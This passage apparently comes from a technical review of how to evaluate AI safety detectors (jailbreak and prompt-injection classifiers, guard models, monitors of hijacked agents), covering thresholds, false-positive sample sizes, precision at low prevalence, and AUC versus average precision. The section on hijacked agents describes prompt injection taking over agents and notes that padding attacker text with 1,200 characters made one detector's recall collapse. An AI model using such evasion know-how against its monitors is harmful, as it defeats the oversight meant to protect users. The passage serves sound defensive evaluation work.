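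A developer can instead assign a weight to each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted error on validation data, with a weight of 50 for the FPR on ordinary prompts and 5 for the share of attacks missed. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of FPR raises the share of attacks caught by more than ten points, so the best threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve falls to 10. When they score the probes on test data, they give false positives on hard negatives a weight of only 2, because they consider an occasional mistake on these acceptable. The weights reflect a judgement about how serious each kind of error is, and another company might reasonably choose different ones.

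### How many benign prompts a test needs

TPR at a fixed FPR means the same thing in a sample of 1,000 benign prompts as in a population of a billion, because FPR is a share of the benign prompts. It therefore avoids the main problem with sampled recall at 10, whose meaning depends on how many items are ranked. Recall at 10 among 99 sampled items is roughly TPR at 10% FPR, and it misleads only when someone reads it as recall at 10 on the full catalogue. At low FPRs, however, TPR depends on the few highest-scoring benign prompts, so the sample has to be large.

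Suppose the tester sets the threshold at the (k + 1)th highest of N benign scores, so that k prompts score above it. A new benign prompt is equally likely to fall into any of the N + 1 positions between and around those scores, and k + 1 of the positions are above the threshold. The FPR on new prompts is therefore (k + 1)/(N + 1) on average. For a threshold that aims for 1%:

| Benign prompts | Prompts above the threshold | Average FPR on new prompts | 95% range |
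|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.1% | 0.55% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.01% | 0.82% to 1.2% |

Some published TPRs at low FPR rest on very few benign examples. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compares detectors on a test set of 109 attacks and 40 benign prompts. Two of the detectors had almost the same AUC, 0.933 and 0.932, but their TPRs at 1% FPR were 0.508 and 0.105. One false positive among 40 benign prompts is an FPR of 2.5%, so a 1% limit allows none, and the highest-scoring benign prompt alone sets the threshold at which TPR is measured. Even with no false positives in the sample, the true FPR at that threshold could be as high as 7%.

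The test with 384 attacks and 384 benign prompts is more informative. A detector that combines several others has an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one based on simple word frequencies. At 1% FPR, the combined detector catches 2% of the attacks and the word-frequency detector catches 11%, but the combined detector catches more at 5% and 10% FPR. Even in this test, though, 1% of the benign prompts is only three or four prompts.

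If a detector flags none of N benign prompts, its FPR probably isn't zero. The largest FPR that would still give this result 5% of the time solves (1 − FPR)ᴺ = 0.05 and is about 3/N. Zero false positives in 1,000 prompts therefore shows only that the FPR is below about 0.3%. In the cyber-misuse paper, all three language model classifiers flagged none of 3,217 benign coding sessions at the stricter of their two settings. The 3/N rule puts the upper limit on their FPR at 0.09%. The paper reports 0.12% because it uses the upper end of a two-sided interval.

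Estimating a low rate takes more prompts than ruling out a high one. For a 95% margin of error equal to half the FPR,

1.96 × √(FPR × (1 − FPR)/N) = FPR/2,

so N is about 15.4/FPR. That is about 1,500 benign prompts for an FPR of 1%, and about 15,000 for 0.1%. In both cases the tester expects to see around 15 false positives.

The error in the threshold carries over to TPR. With P harmful prompts and a ROC curve of slope s at the chosen point,

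variance of TPR ≈ TPR(1 − TPR)/P + s² × FPR(1 − FPR)/N.

If the scores for the two kinds of prompts follow bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.95, the ROC curve has a slope of 15 at 1% FPR. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the standard error of the TPR is 0.05, and 90% of the variance comes from the benign prompts, which set the threshold. For SAA on Llama-2, the TPR rises about 40 times as fast as the FPR near the threshold. With roughly 1,000 calibration prompts, the number Tehabsim and colleagues used, the threshold alone contributes a standard error of about 0.28. A measured TPR of 0.114 might easily have been 0.5 with another calibration sample.

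A cautious operator can raise the threshold until the FPR is very likely to stay within the budget. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) does this for monitors of AI agents. On one benchmark, a monitor with an AUC of 0.957 had a TPR of 0.642 at a threshold certified for 5% FPR. On new requests from another benchmark, its actual FPR was only 2.1%, less than half the budget, and its TPR was 0.71, below the 0.80 that the researchers had set as the minimum for a useful alarm. More benign calibration data would usually reduce the loss of TPR from setting the threshold so cautiously.

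### False positives on real traffic

Collecting 15,000 realistic benign prompts is hard for an academic group, but a company with a popular product can get them within minutes. The cyber-misuse paper, from the company Reflection AI, includes sessions from its own deployments. The researchers set ICP's thresholds so that they flagged at most 5% of a mixed set of benign validation sessions, and then tested ICP on each source separately:

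| Source of test sessions | Harmful sessions detected | Benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan, a security company | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| All four | 94.1% | 5.4% |

ICP misses more harm and flags more harmless sessions in the deployment data than in the synthetic data. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, so the deployment sessions are harder for ICP to classify. The gap in detection is larger at stricter thresholds, which aim for 1% FPR. At those thresholds, ICP detects 92.1% of harmful synthetic sessions and 72.7% of harmful deployment sessions. The Gray Swan FPR is a rough figure, with a standard error of nearly nine percentage points.

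The deployment sessions aren't a random sample of traffic either. About 45% of them contain harm, a share far higher than would be normal for a real product. The same thresholds flagged only 0.56% of the 3,217 benign coding sessions, which came from real users. The 5% figure therefore applies to a difficult mixture of benign sessions, and ordinary programmers would see far fewer interruptions.

The unit in which a paper reports FPR also matters, because a rate per message can make a detector seem much less disruptive than a rate per conversation. ICP flags 0.80% of the steps in wholly benign sessions, but one false alarm is enough to interrupt the whole session. If a detector had an independent 0.1% chance of flagging each benign message, it would interrupt 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, of benign conversations with 50 messages.

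Anthropic has published refusal rates on its production traffic for several generations of its constitutional classifiers, which it trains on synthetic examples generated from written rules. The first three rows of the table come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), and the rest from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Production traffic refused |
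|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | about 44% |
| Improved version, 2025 | about 1.74% |
| Version for chemical weapons, 2025 | 0.38 points more than without it |
| Previous generation, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% |
| Final version, December 2025 | 0.050% |

Nobody labelled all these conversations as harmful or benign, but the share of traffic that a detector flags can stand in for its FPR if harmful traffic is rare compared with flagged traffic. The equation for observed refusal rates applies here too, with the harmful share of traffic, π, in place of the true refusal rate. Since TPR is between 0 and 1, the FPR must lie between (share flagged − π)/(1 − π) and (share flagged)/(1 − π). If a detector flags 0.05% of traffic and 0.001% of traffic is harmful, its FPR is between 0.049% and 0.050%.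 If 0.03% were harmful, the FPR could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 2025 increase as refusals of harmless queries, which treats nearly all the extra refusals as false positives. That is probably close to the truth for ordinary users and weapons-related questions, though the true share of harmful requests isn't public.

The 2026 figures also show how well thresholds transfer from WildChat to production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the previous-generation system and the single classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and on production traffic they refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively. WildChat therefore overestimated their refusal rates by factors of 1.4 and 2.6. This error is in the opposite direction from the one with Dolly, so it would reduce detection instead of annoying users. Even a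 threshold set on real users' prompts is only approximate for a different product.

The 0.38-point increase, measured on 5,000 random conversations, corresponds to 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a web page about the same results, describes the increase as not statistically significant. A sample of 5,000 is much too small for the later systems. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, it would contain two or three refusals on average, and none 8% of the time. By the formula above, estimating that rate to within half its value takes about 31,000 conversations.

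Harmful prompts hidden in unlabelled traffic barely affect AUC, but they can make a threshold set on that traffic too high. Suppose 0.1% of a sample is harmful, the operator sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of the sample, and the detector gives the harmful prompts the highest scores. The threshold then ends up near the lowest-scoring harmful prompt, above every benign one, and the detector may miss attacks that it could have caught with no false positives. The operator can avoid this by reading the flagged prompts and removing the harmful ones before setting the threshold.

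### Reasons to keep AUC

A common argument for AUC is that it doesn't depend on prevalence. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tests probes that detect a model's mistakes in using software tools, gives this as a reason to use AUC for comparing models that make mistakes at different rates. This is a good reason to prefer AUC to F1 or average precision, but not to TPR at a fixed FPR, which doesn't depend on prevalence either.

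A better argument for AUC is that it needs less data. In the bell-curve example with 1,000 prompts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.005 for an AUC of 0.95 and 0.05 for the TPR at 1% FPR. An improvement in AUC from 0.95 to 0.96 is two standard errors. The same improvement raises TPR from 0.50 to 0.56, which is 1.2 standard errors, so a tester would need nearly three times as many prompts for the TPR difference to reach two. For a developer comparing many versions of one detector on a small test set, AUC may well be the better choice. But the calculation holds only if all the versions have ROC curves of the same general shape, and the curves for MTK and the linear probe on Llama-3 have different shapes.

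Some detectors also run at higher FPRs. In Anthropic's final system, a probe that needs little computation runs on all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a more accurate classifier. The decision then uses both the classifier and the probe. A false positive at the first stage uses some computation but doesn't block anyone. In the comparison of jailbreak detectors, ranking by AUC gave the wrong order at 5% FPR for only four of 40 pairs, so AUC would be a fairly good guide for choosing such a probe.

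AUC also helps to explain a low TPR. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect and MTK both catch almost no SAA prompts at 5% FPR. HiddenDetect's AUC for SAA is 0.09, so these attacks usually score lower than benign prompts, and no reasonable threshold would help. MTK's AUC is 0.918, so SAA prompts usually score higher than benign ones, but almost none pass the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with SAA examples that weren't in the test, its TPR for SAA rose from 0.002 to 1.000. Its average TPR for the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727, which is probably a good trade on Llama-3. On Mistral, the same change lowered the TPR for SAA from 0.438 to 0.324 and the average for the others from 0.472 to 0.095.

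## Average precision and alert budgets when harm is rare

TPR and FPR don't depend on how common harm is, but the share of alerts that turn out to be real does. If a share π of all prompts is harmful, true alerts make up π × TPR of the traffic and false alerts make up (1 − π) × FPR, so

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% has a precision of 0.99 when half the prompts are harmful. When one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, its precision is 0.08, which means about 11 false alerts for every true one.

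Sampled tests of recommenders have the same problem. With one hidden item among 10,000, prevalence is 0.01%, and ranking that item against 99 sampled items raises it to 1%. A safety test with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts raises the prevalence of harm to 50%. Higher prevalence leaves AUC unchanged but increases average precision and F1, by different amounts for different detectors.

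### A reversal caused by prevalence alone

In an invented example, detector X gives half the harmful prompts a score that only 0.01% of benign prompts exceed, and the other half a score that 30% exceed. Detector Y gives every harmful prompt the same score, which 1% of benign prompts exceed. AUC is one minus the average of these percentages over the harmful prompts, so at any prevalence it is 1 − (0.0001 + 0.30)/2 = 0.85 for X and 0.99 for Y.

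In a balanced test, X has a precision of almost 1 for the first half of the harmful prompts and 0.77 for the second half, so its average precision is 0.88. When one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, those precisions drop to 0.83 and 0.003, and its average precision drops to 0.42. Y's average precision drops from 0.99 to 0.09.

| Harmful share of prompts | Average precision, X | Average precision, Y |
|---|---|---|
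| 50% | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 2% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 0.01% | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The two detectors switch order at a prevalence of about 1%. Discarding benign prompts to balance the test removes most of the false positives for both detectors, but this helps X less because it has very few at its strict threshold. A larger balanced test would estimate the scores more precisely but still put the detectors in the wrong order. Recommender C lost to A in the sampled test for the same reason. C's strength was one excellent rank, which sampling the negatives could barely improve.

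*Evaluating link prediction* (2025) tests whether prevalence changes the ranking of real link-prediction methods. It compares the methods' AUPRC on a balanced test set and on one with a 1:10 imbalance. The two rankings differ somewhat, and the difference is larger for a precision measure that uses a single threshold.

F1 can reverse as well. In terms of the two rates,

F1 = 2π × TPR / [π × (1 + TPR) + (1 − π) × FPR].

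In the comparison of refusal detectors on 200 answers, 47% of the answers were refusals, and the fine-tuned judge had an F1 of 0.90 against 0.70 for keyword matching. If only 1% of answers were refusals and both detectors kept the same TPR and FPR, the judge's F1 would be 0.13 and keyword matching's would be 0.21. Keyword matching has the higher F1 when refusals make up less than about 9% of answers. That threshold is rough because keyword matching had only four false positives and the judge 13, but many models refuse far fewer than 9% of ordinary requests.

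### Review budgets

Some detectors block a prompt when its score passes a threshold. Others produce a ranked list for human reviewers, who have time to read only part of it. Shmueli (2019), in *Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications*, treats these as different tasks, because in the second only the top of the list affects what anyone does.

Recall at k describes the second task, but the tester has to convert k into a share of traffic, because the top 10 is 0.1% of 10,000 prompts and 10% of 100. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 prompts are harmful. X ranks five of them near the top, with about one benign prompt above them, so a reviewer who reads the top 10 finds five harmful prompts. Y ranks about 100 benign prompts above all the harmful ones, so the reviewer finds none. If a tester keeps the 10 harmful prompts and a random 90 of the benign ones, the top 10 still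 contains five harmful prompts for X, but about nine for Y.

Shmueli recommends two measures that marketing analysts use to decide which customers to contact. Cumulative gains count the positives among the top n cases. Lift is the share of positives in the top n divided by their share overall, so X's lift in the example is 0.5/0.001 = 500. Recall, precision and lift all rank detectors the same way when the budget and traffic are fixed, because each is then the number of harmful prompts found multiplied by a constant.

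Which classifier ranks higher can still depend on the size of the budget. Y finds all ten harmful prompts once the budget reaches 110 prompts, or 1.1% of traffic, while X still finds only five. Shmueli reproduces a marketing example in which one classifier earns the most with no limit on spending and another earns the most when the company can contact only 8% of customers.

When harmful prompts make up a much smaller share of traffic than the alert budget, nearly all flagged prompts are benign, so a budget of 1% of traffic is almost the same as an FPR of 1%. TPR at a fixed FPR is then a good estimate of recall within the budget, and testers can measure it without knowing the prevalence. But in a balanced test, where half the prompts are harmful, a perfect detector would fill a 10% budget entirely with harmful prompts and still miss 80% of them.

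Low precision can result from the alert budget rather than the detector. If 0.1% of prompts are harmful and reviewers read 1% of traffic, even a perfect detector has a precision of only 10%. That may be acceptable if the reviewer is an inexpensive second classifier, but not if it is a person.

### Correcting precision for prevalence

A tester can correct for prevalence without collecting any more prompts. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give each false positive a weight:

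calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)].

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, π is the prevalence of harmful prompts in the test, and π₀ is the prevalence the tester wants results for. For a balanced test and a target prevalence of one in 1,000, the weight w on false positives is 999, so each false positive counts as 999. Averaging the weighted precision over the harmful prompts gives calibrated average precision.

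Rescaling the ranks in a sampled recommender test is the same repair. With one hidden item and m sampled ones, π/(1 − π) is 1/m. In the full catalogue of n items, (1 − π₀)/π₀ is n − 1. The weight is therefore (n − 1)/m, and if s − 1 sampled items beat the hidden one,

calibrated precision = 1 / [1 + (s − 1)(n − 1)/m].

This equals one divided by the rescaled rank. The tester needs to know the size of the catalogue for a recommender but only the prevalence for a detector, so the correction works for detectors even though nobody can count all the possible benign prompts.

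Siblini and colleagues compared their formula with an older method based on random sampling. The older method randomly removes cases until the test set has the target prevalence, computes the metric, and averages the results over many repetitions. On a set of credit card transactions with 0.17% fraud, the formula gave nearly the same values as 1,000 repetitions of the older method. For recommenders, the average over random samples differs much more from a calculation based on the average rank, because each hidden item is ranked against only its own small sample. When a test has thousands of cases, this distortion mostly disappears, but the effect of the change in prevalence remains.

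They also ranked 30 models on each of more than 600 datasets. Across datasets that were mostly fairly balanced, the average rank correlation between any two metrics was at least 0.81. On the four datasets with less than 1% positives, many metrics disagreed about the best model. Calibrating average precision to a prevalence of 50% on these four made it agree more with AUC than with the uncalibrated version. Average precision on a rebalanced test is therefore partly a substitute for AUC, as it is in a recommender test with very few sampled items. Four datasets are not many, but the result is what we would expect from the recommender mathematics.

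The choice of π₀ matters for the same reason. Siblini and colleagues suggest a realistic value, such as the average over past data, rather than an arbitrary 50%. To prepare for deployment, they suggest the lowest prevalence the developer expects, which gives the worst case. A safety team that doesn't know the prevalence could publish precision at several possible prevalences, or publish TPR and FPR so that readers can calculate precision themselves.

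Weighting cannot correct for false positives that are missing because the sample is too small. If a tester runs detector X on 1,000 benign prompts, there is a 90% chance that none of them exceeds its strict threshold. In that case, the calibrated precision at that threshold is 1 instead of the true 0.83. If one benign prompt does exceed the threshold, the estimate drops to 0.33. By the rule from the previous section, estimating an FPR of 0.01% to within half its value takes about 154,000 benign prompts.

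### Detecting hijacked agents

A successful prompt injection lets an attacker take control of an AI agent. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that check records of an agent's tool use for signs that it has been hijacked. They audited eleven published evaluations. In the test sets that contained both classes, between 16% and 86% of the cases were attacks or other anomalies. Only four evaluations reported a measure that covers all thresholds, and none varied the share of attacks. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed some work.

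They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions. The main test has 831 hijacked sessions, 600 ordinary benign ones and 225 hard negatives. Two of the detectors are logistic regressions, one on general features of behaviour such as session length, and one that also counts which tools the agent used. A small neural network reads the sequence of tools, and another detector uses the frequencies of words in the whole session. The last is a prompted monitor from Meta, running on Llama 3.3 70B, which judges whether each action serves the user's request. The table assumes that 2% of sessions are hijacked. The last three columns use thresholds that caught 80% of attacks in the AgentDrift training data:

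| Detector | AUC | Average precision at 2% | Recall | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.152 | 0.795 | 0.054 | 294 |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.232 | 0.771 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.382 | 0.682 | 0.238 | 58 |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.763 | 1.000 | 15 |
| Prompted monitor | 0.856 | 0.089 | 0.769 | 0.083 | 185 |

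The behaviour-and-tools detector has an AUC of 0.879, but if 20 of every 1,000 sessions are attacks, it produces 12 false alerts for every true one. Analysts would have to read 203 of those 1,000 sessions to find 15 of the 20 attacks. The detector's precision is 0.80 on the nearly balanced test set, but it would be 0.004 if one session in 1,000 were hijacked.

The prompted monitor has a higher AUC than the behaviour detector, but a lower average precision at a realistic prevalence of 2%. The 95% intervals for average precision don't overlap, although those for AUC do slightly. The monitor has the higher precision when both detectors catch nearly 80% of attacks, so the behaviour detector's advantage in average precision must come from higher thresholds.

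But it isn't a reason to deploy the behaviour detector, because that detector relies heavily on the length of the tools' outputs, which an attacker can change. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the attackers' text, the recall of the behaviour-and-tools detector fell from 0.771 to 0.033. They didn't test whether the longer attacks would still succeed.

The word-frequency detector flagged none of the 825 negatives, but its FPR could be as high as 0.4%. Its precision could therefore be as low as about 0.77 at 2% prevalence and 0.15 at 0.1%. Its near-perfect AUC is weak evidence of how well it would detect real attacks, because each type of session in AgentDrift came from its own template, with distinctive words.

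Precision also depends on which negatives are in the test. The behaviour-and-tools detector flags 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision is 0.117 if all the negatives are ordinary, 0.076 with the mix in the test, and 0.039 if all are hard. Switching from ordinary to hard negatives lowers precision as much as reducing prevalence from 2% to 0.6% would.

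A tester can correct for both prevalence and the mix of negatives by averaging the FPRs with realistic weights before calculating precision. If hard negatives made up 2% of benign sessions, the FPR would be 0.98 × 11.8% + 0.02 × 38.7% = 12.3%, and precision at 2% prevalence would be 0.113. Correcting only the prevalence would give 0.076, which is too low for that traffic.

In an earlier version of the study, the researchers lowered the prevalence by discarding hijacked sessions at random until only 2% of the remaining sessions were hijacked. The confidence interval for the behaviour-and-tools detector's average precision was then about two and a half times as wide as with weighting, which uses every session.

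#### Failed attacks as negatives

An attack that fails to hijack the agent is a difficult case to label. Abbasi and colleagues count it as a negative because they want to detect hijacked agents, but an operator might well want an alert about the attempt. They measured the effect of this choice on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, with 2,294 hijacked and 392 benign sessions, and then added 4,987 failed attacks to the negatives. The trained detectors had learned from AgentDrift only. The prompted monitor ran on two language models:

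| Detector | AUC, benign negatives | AUC, failed attacks added |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.626 |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.473 | 0.626 |
| Tool sequence | 0.513 | 0.645 |
| Word frequencies | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Monitor, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 0.916 |
| Monitor, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 0.918 |

None of the trained detectors can distinguish hijacked sessions from benign ones on AgentDojo, but adding failed attacks to the negatives raises their AUC well above chance. Failed attacks make up 93% of the enlarged set of negatives, and the trained detectors give them lower scores than benign sessions. By the mixture formula, the behaviour-and-tools detector has an AUC of 0.64 against failed attacks alone. A reader who saw only the second column could wrongly conclude that training on AgentDrift enables these detectors to recognise hijacked agents elsewhere.

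The monitor remains far ahead in both columns, but most of its alerts are false when attacks are rare. With Llama and Meta's rule for raising an alert, it flags 90.0% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17.3% of benign ones, so its precision at 2% prevalence is 0.096. With Claude, it flags only 3.8% of benign sessions, and precision rises to 0.32 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.59). On AgentDrift, the Claude version's precision is only 0.054. The monitor's usefulness therefore depends on the traffic at least as much as on the language model.

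### What guard-model reports measure

Reports on guard models have mostly used metrics that depend on prevalence, and early test sets probably contained far more harm than ordinary traffic does. Inan and colleagues used AUPRC as the main metric for Llama Guard. They labelled 13,997 prompts, 48% of which were unsafe, and set aside a random quarter for testing. Llama Guard's AUPRC on this test was 0.945. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so it would score about 0.48 on this test and 0.001 if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful.

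Their results for single categories also mix different prevalences. Llama Guard had to separate each category from all other prompts, including harmful prompts of other kinds. Inan and colleagues left out those other harmful prompts when they tested the commercial moderation tools, and they warn that losing these hard negatives may make the tools' results too optimistic. Leaving them out also raises the prevalence, for example from 28% to 35% for criminal planning. Both effects favour the commercial tools, so Llama Guard's lead in these comparisons is probably larger than published.

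Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports AUPRC and the best F1 over all thresholds. About 41% of its own test examples are harmful. On the prompts in that test, the largest of the three models has the highest F1, 0.830, and the lowest AUPRC, 0.883. The gaps between the models are only about 0.01, so this is weak evidence about which is best, but it shows that the ranking can depend on the metric.

More recent reports have usually used F1. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives its largest model an average F1 of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for an earlier model, PolyGuard. The 90.0 average uses whichever of the strict and loose modes did better on each benchmark. Using a single mode throughout would give an average of 86.2 for strict or 86.3 for loose, both slightly below PolyGuard's. Choosing the mode from the test results gives Qwen3Guard an advantage that the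 other models didn't have, although an operator might reasonably choose a mode to suit each product.

SimpleSafetyTests, one of the seven benchmarks, seems to contain no benign prompts. Every score on it is a value that F1 can take with 100 harmful prompts and perfect precision. For example, 99 detections give an F1 of 2 × 0.99/1.99, or 99.5%. A model that flagged everything would score 100%. Including this benchmark in the average rewards models for flagging more.

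Releases from 2026 differ in how they combine F1 scores:

- *GLiGuard* (2026) reports macro-averaged F1 on five prompt benchmarks, including SimpleSafetyTests, and follows the protocol from WildGuard.
- *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) averages F1 over seven benchmarks and adds precision and recall. Its smaller model scores 90.9 on average, with 100 on SimpleSafetyTests and 83.5 on ToxicChat.
- *RealGuard* (2026) weights each benchmark by its number of examples, for both harmful prompts and refusals. One model in its refusal comparison scores 94.1 on XSTest and 88.4 on WildGuard's test, and the weighted average is 89.6. An equal average would be 91.2.
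- *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports false-positive and false-negative rates as well as F1, and gives only recall for test sets without benign prompts.

The term "macro-F1" can be ambiguous. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, it is the average F1 over benchmarks, while in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* it is the average of the F1 for unsafe prompts and the F1 for safe ones.

The last of these reports is the most useful for deployment, since a reader can put the two error rates into the precision formula with any prevalence. A reader can also work out the error rates from precision and recall on a single test if the report states the share of harmful prompts. For example, a precision of 92% and a recall of 90% on a balanced test imply an FPR of 0.90 × 0.08/0.92 = 7.8%. If 1% of traffic were harmful and the benign prompts were equally difficult, precision would be 10%, and F1 would fall from 0.91 to 0.19. This calculation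 doesn't work with precision and recall averaged over several benchmarks.

### The dispute over AUC and average precision

Many researchers recommend AUPRC over AUC whenever positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for precision-recall curves in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated two classifiers, each with an AUC of 0.8, one that does well at the top of the ranking and one that does poorly there. The score distributions they used imply that at 1% FPR the first catches 32% of positives and the second catches 4%. With 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, the second has a precision of about 25% when it has found half the positives. In a balanced test, its precision at that point is 75%, but its ROC curve looks the same in both tests.

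They also tested tools that search for microRNA genes, which produce small molecules that help to regulate other genes. Positives made up 7% of the first test set and 0.8% of the second. These are the results for three of the five tools:

| Tool | AUC, first set | AUPRC, first set | AUC, second set | AUPRC, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.945 | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.976 | 0.707 | 0.024 |
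| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.559 | 0.886 | 0.054 |

On both sets, the classifier with the highest AUC is not the one with the highest AUPRC. The results change between the sets for more than one reason, because the negatives in the first are artificial sequences made by shuffling real ones, while those in the second are candidates from a worm's genome. Prevalence can't explain the change in AUC, so the source of the positives or negatives must have contributed.

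McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC. They write the two metrics in the same form, as averages over the scores t of the positives:

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / flagged share(t)].

The flagged share is the fraction of all cases that score above t. Dividing by it makes AUPRC top-heavy, because false positives count for more at high thresholds, where the detector flags few cases. For detector X at one harmful prompt in 1,000, the ratio inside the second average is 0.17 at the strict threshold and almost 1 at the loose one. For detector Y, the ratio is 0.91, although Y's FPR is only 1%.

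McDermott and colleagues think the choice between AUC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUC both when nobody knows how people will use the model and when missed positives are especially harmful, as in cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as when chemists can afford to test only a few candidate drugs.

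To test their fairness argument, they simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, and repeatedly chose the change to the scores that most improved one metric. Both groups improved together when the metric was AUC, but with AUPRC the group with more positives benefited far more, and in one version of the experiment the other group's AUC fell. Results on four real datasets were mixed, but the effect was stronger where the groups' shares of positives differed more. A developer who uses AUPRC to select a multilingual detector could therefore neglect a language in which harmful prompts are rare.

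McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The advice is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that AUC can be deceptive because a low FPR may still mean many false positives. That is a good reason not to assume that a high AUC means few false alerts, but McDermott and colleagues are right to separate this from the claim that AUC ranks two detectors wrongly, which it doesn't show.

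But AUC can still be misleading when the budget is small. Y has the higher AUC, yet X is the better choice for an operator who can review only 0.1% of traffic. Average precision can mislead too. At one harmful prompt in 1,000, X has a much higher average precision, but an operator who can tolerate a 1% FPR would catch every harmful prompt with Y and only half with X. When the operator knows the budget, the share of harmful prompts that each detector catches within it is a better guide than AUC or average precision.
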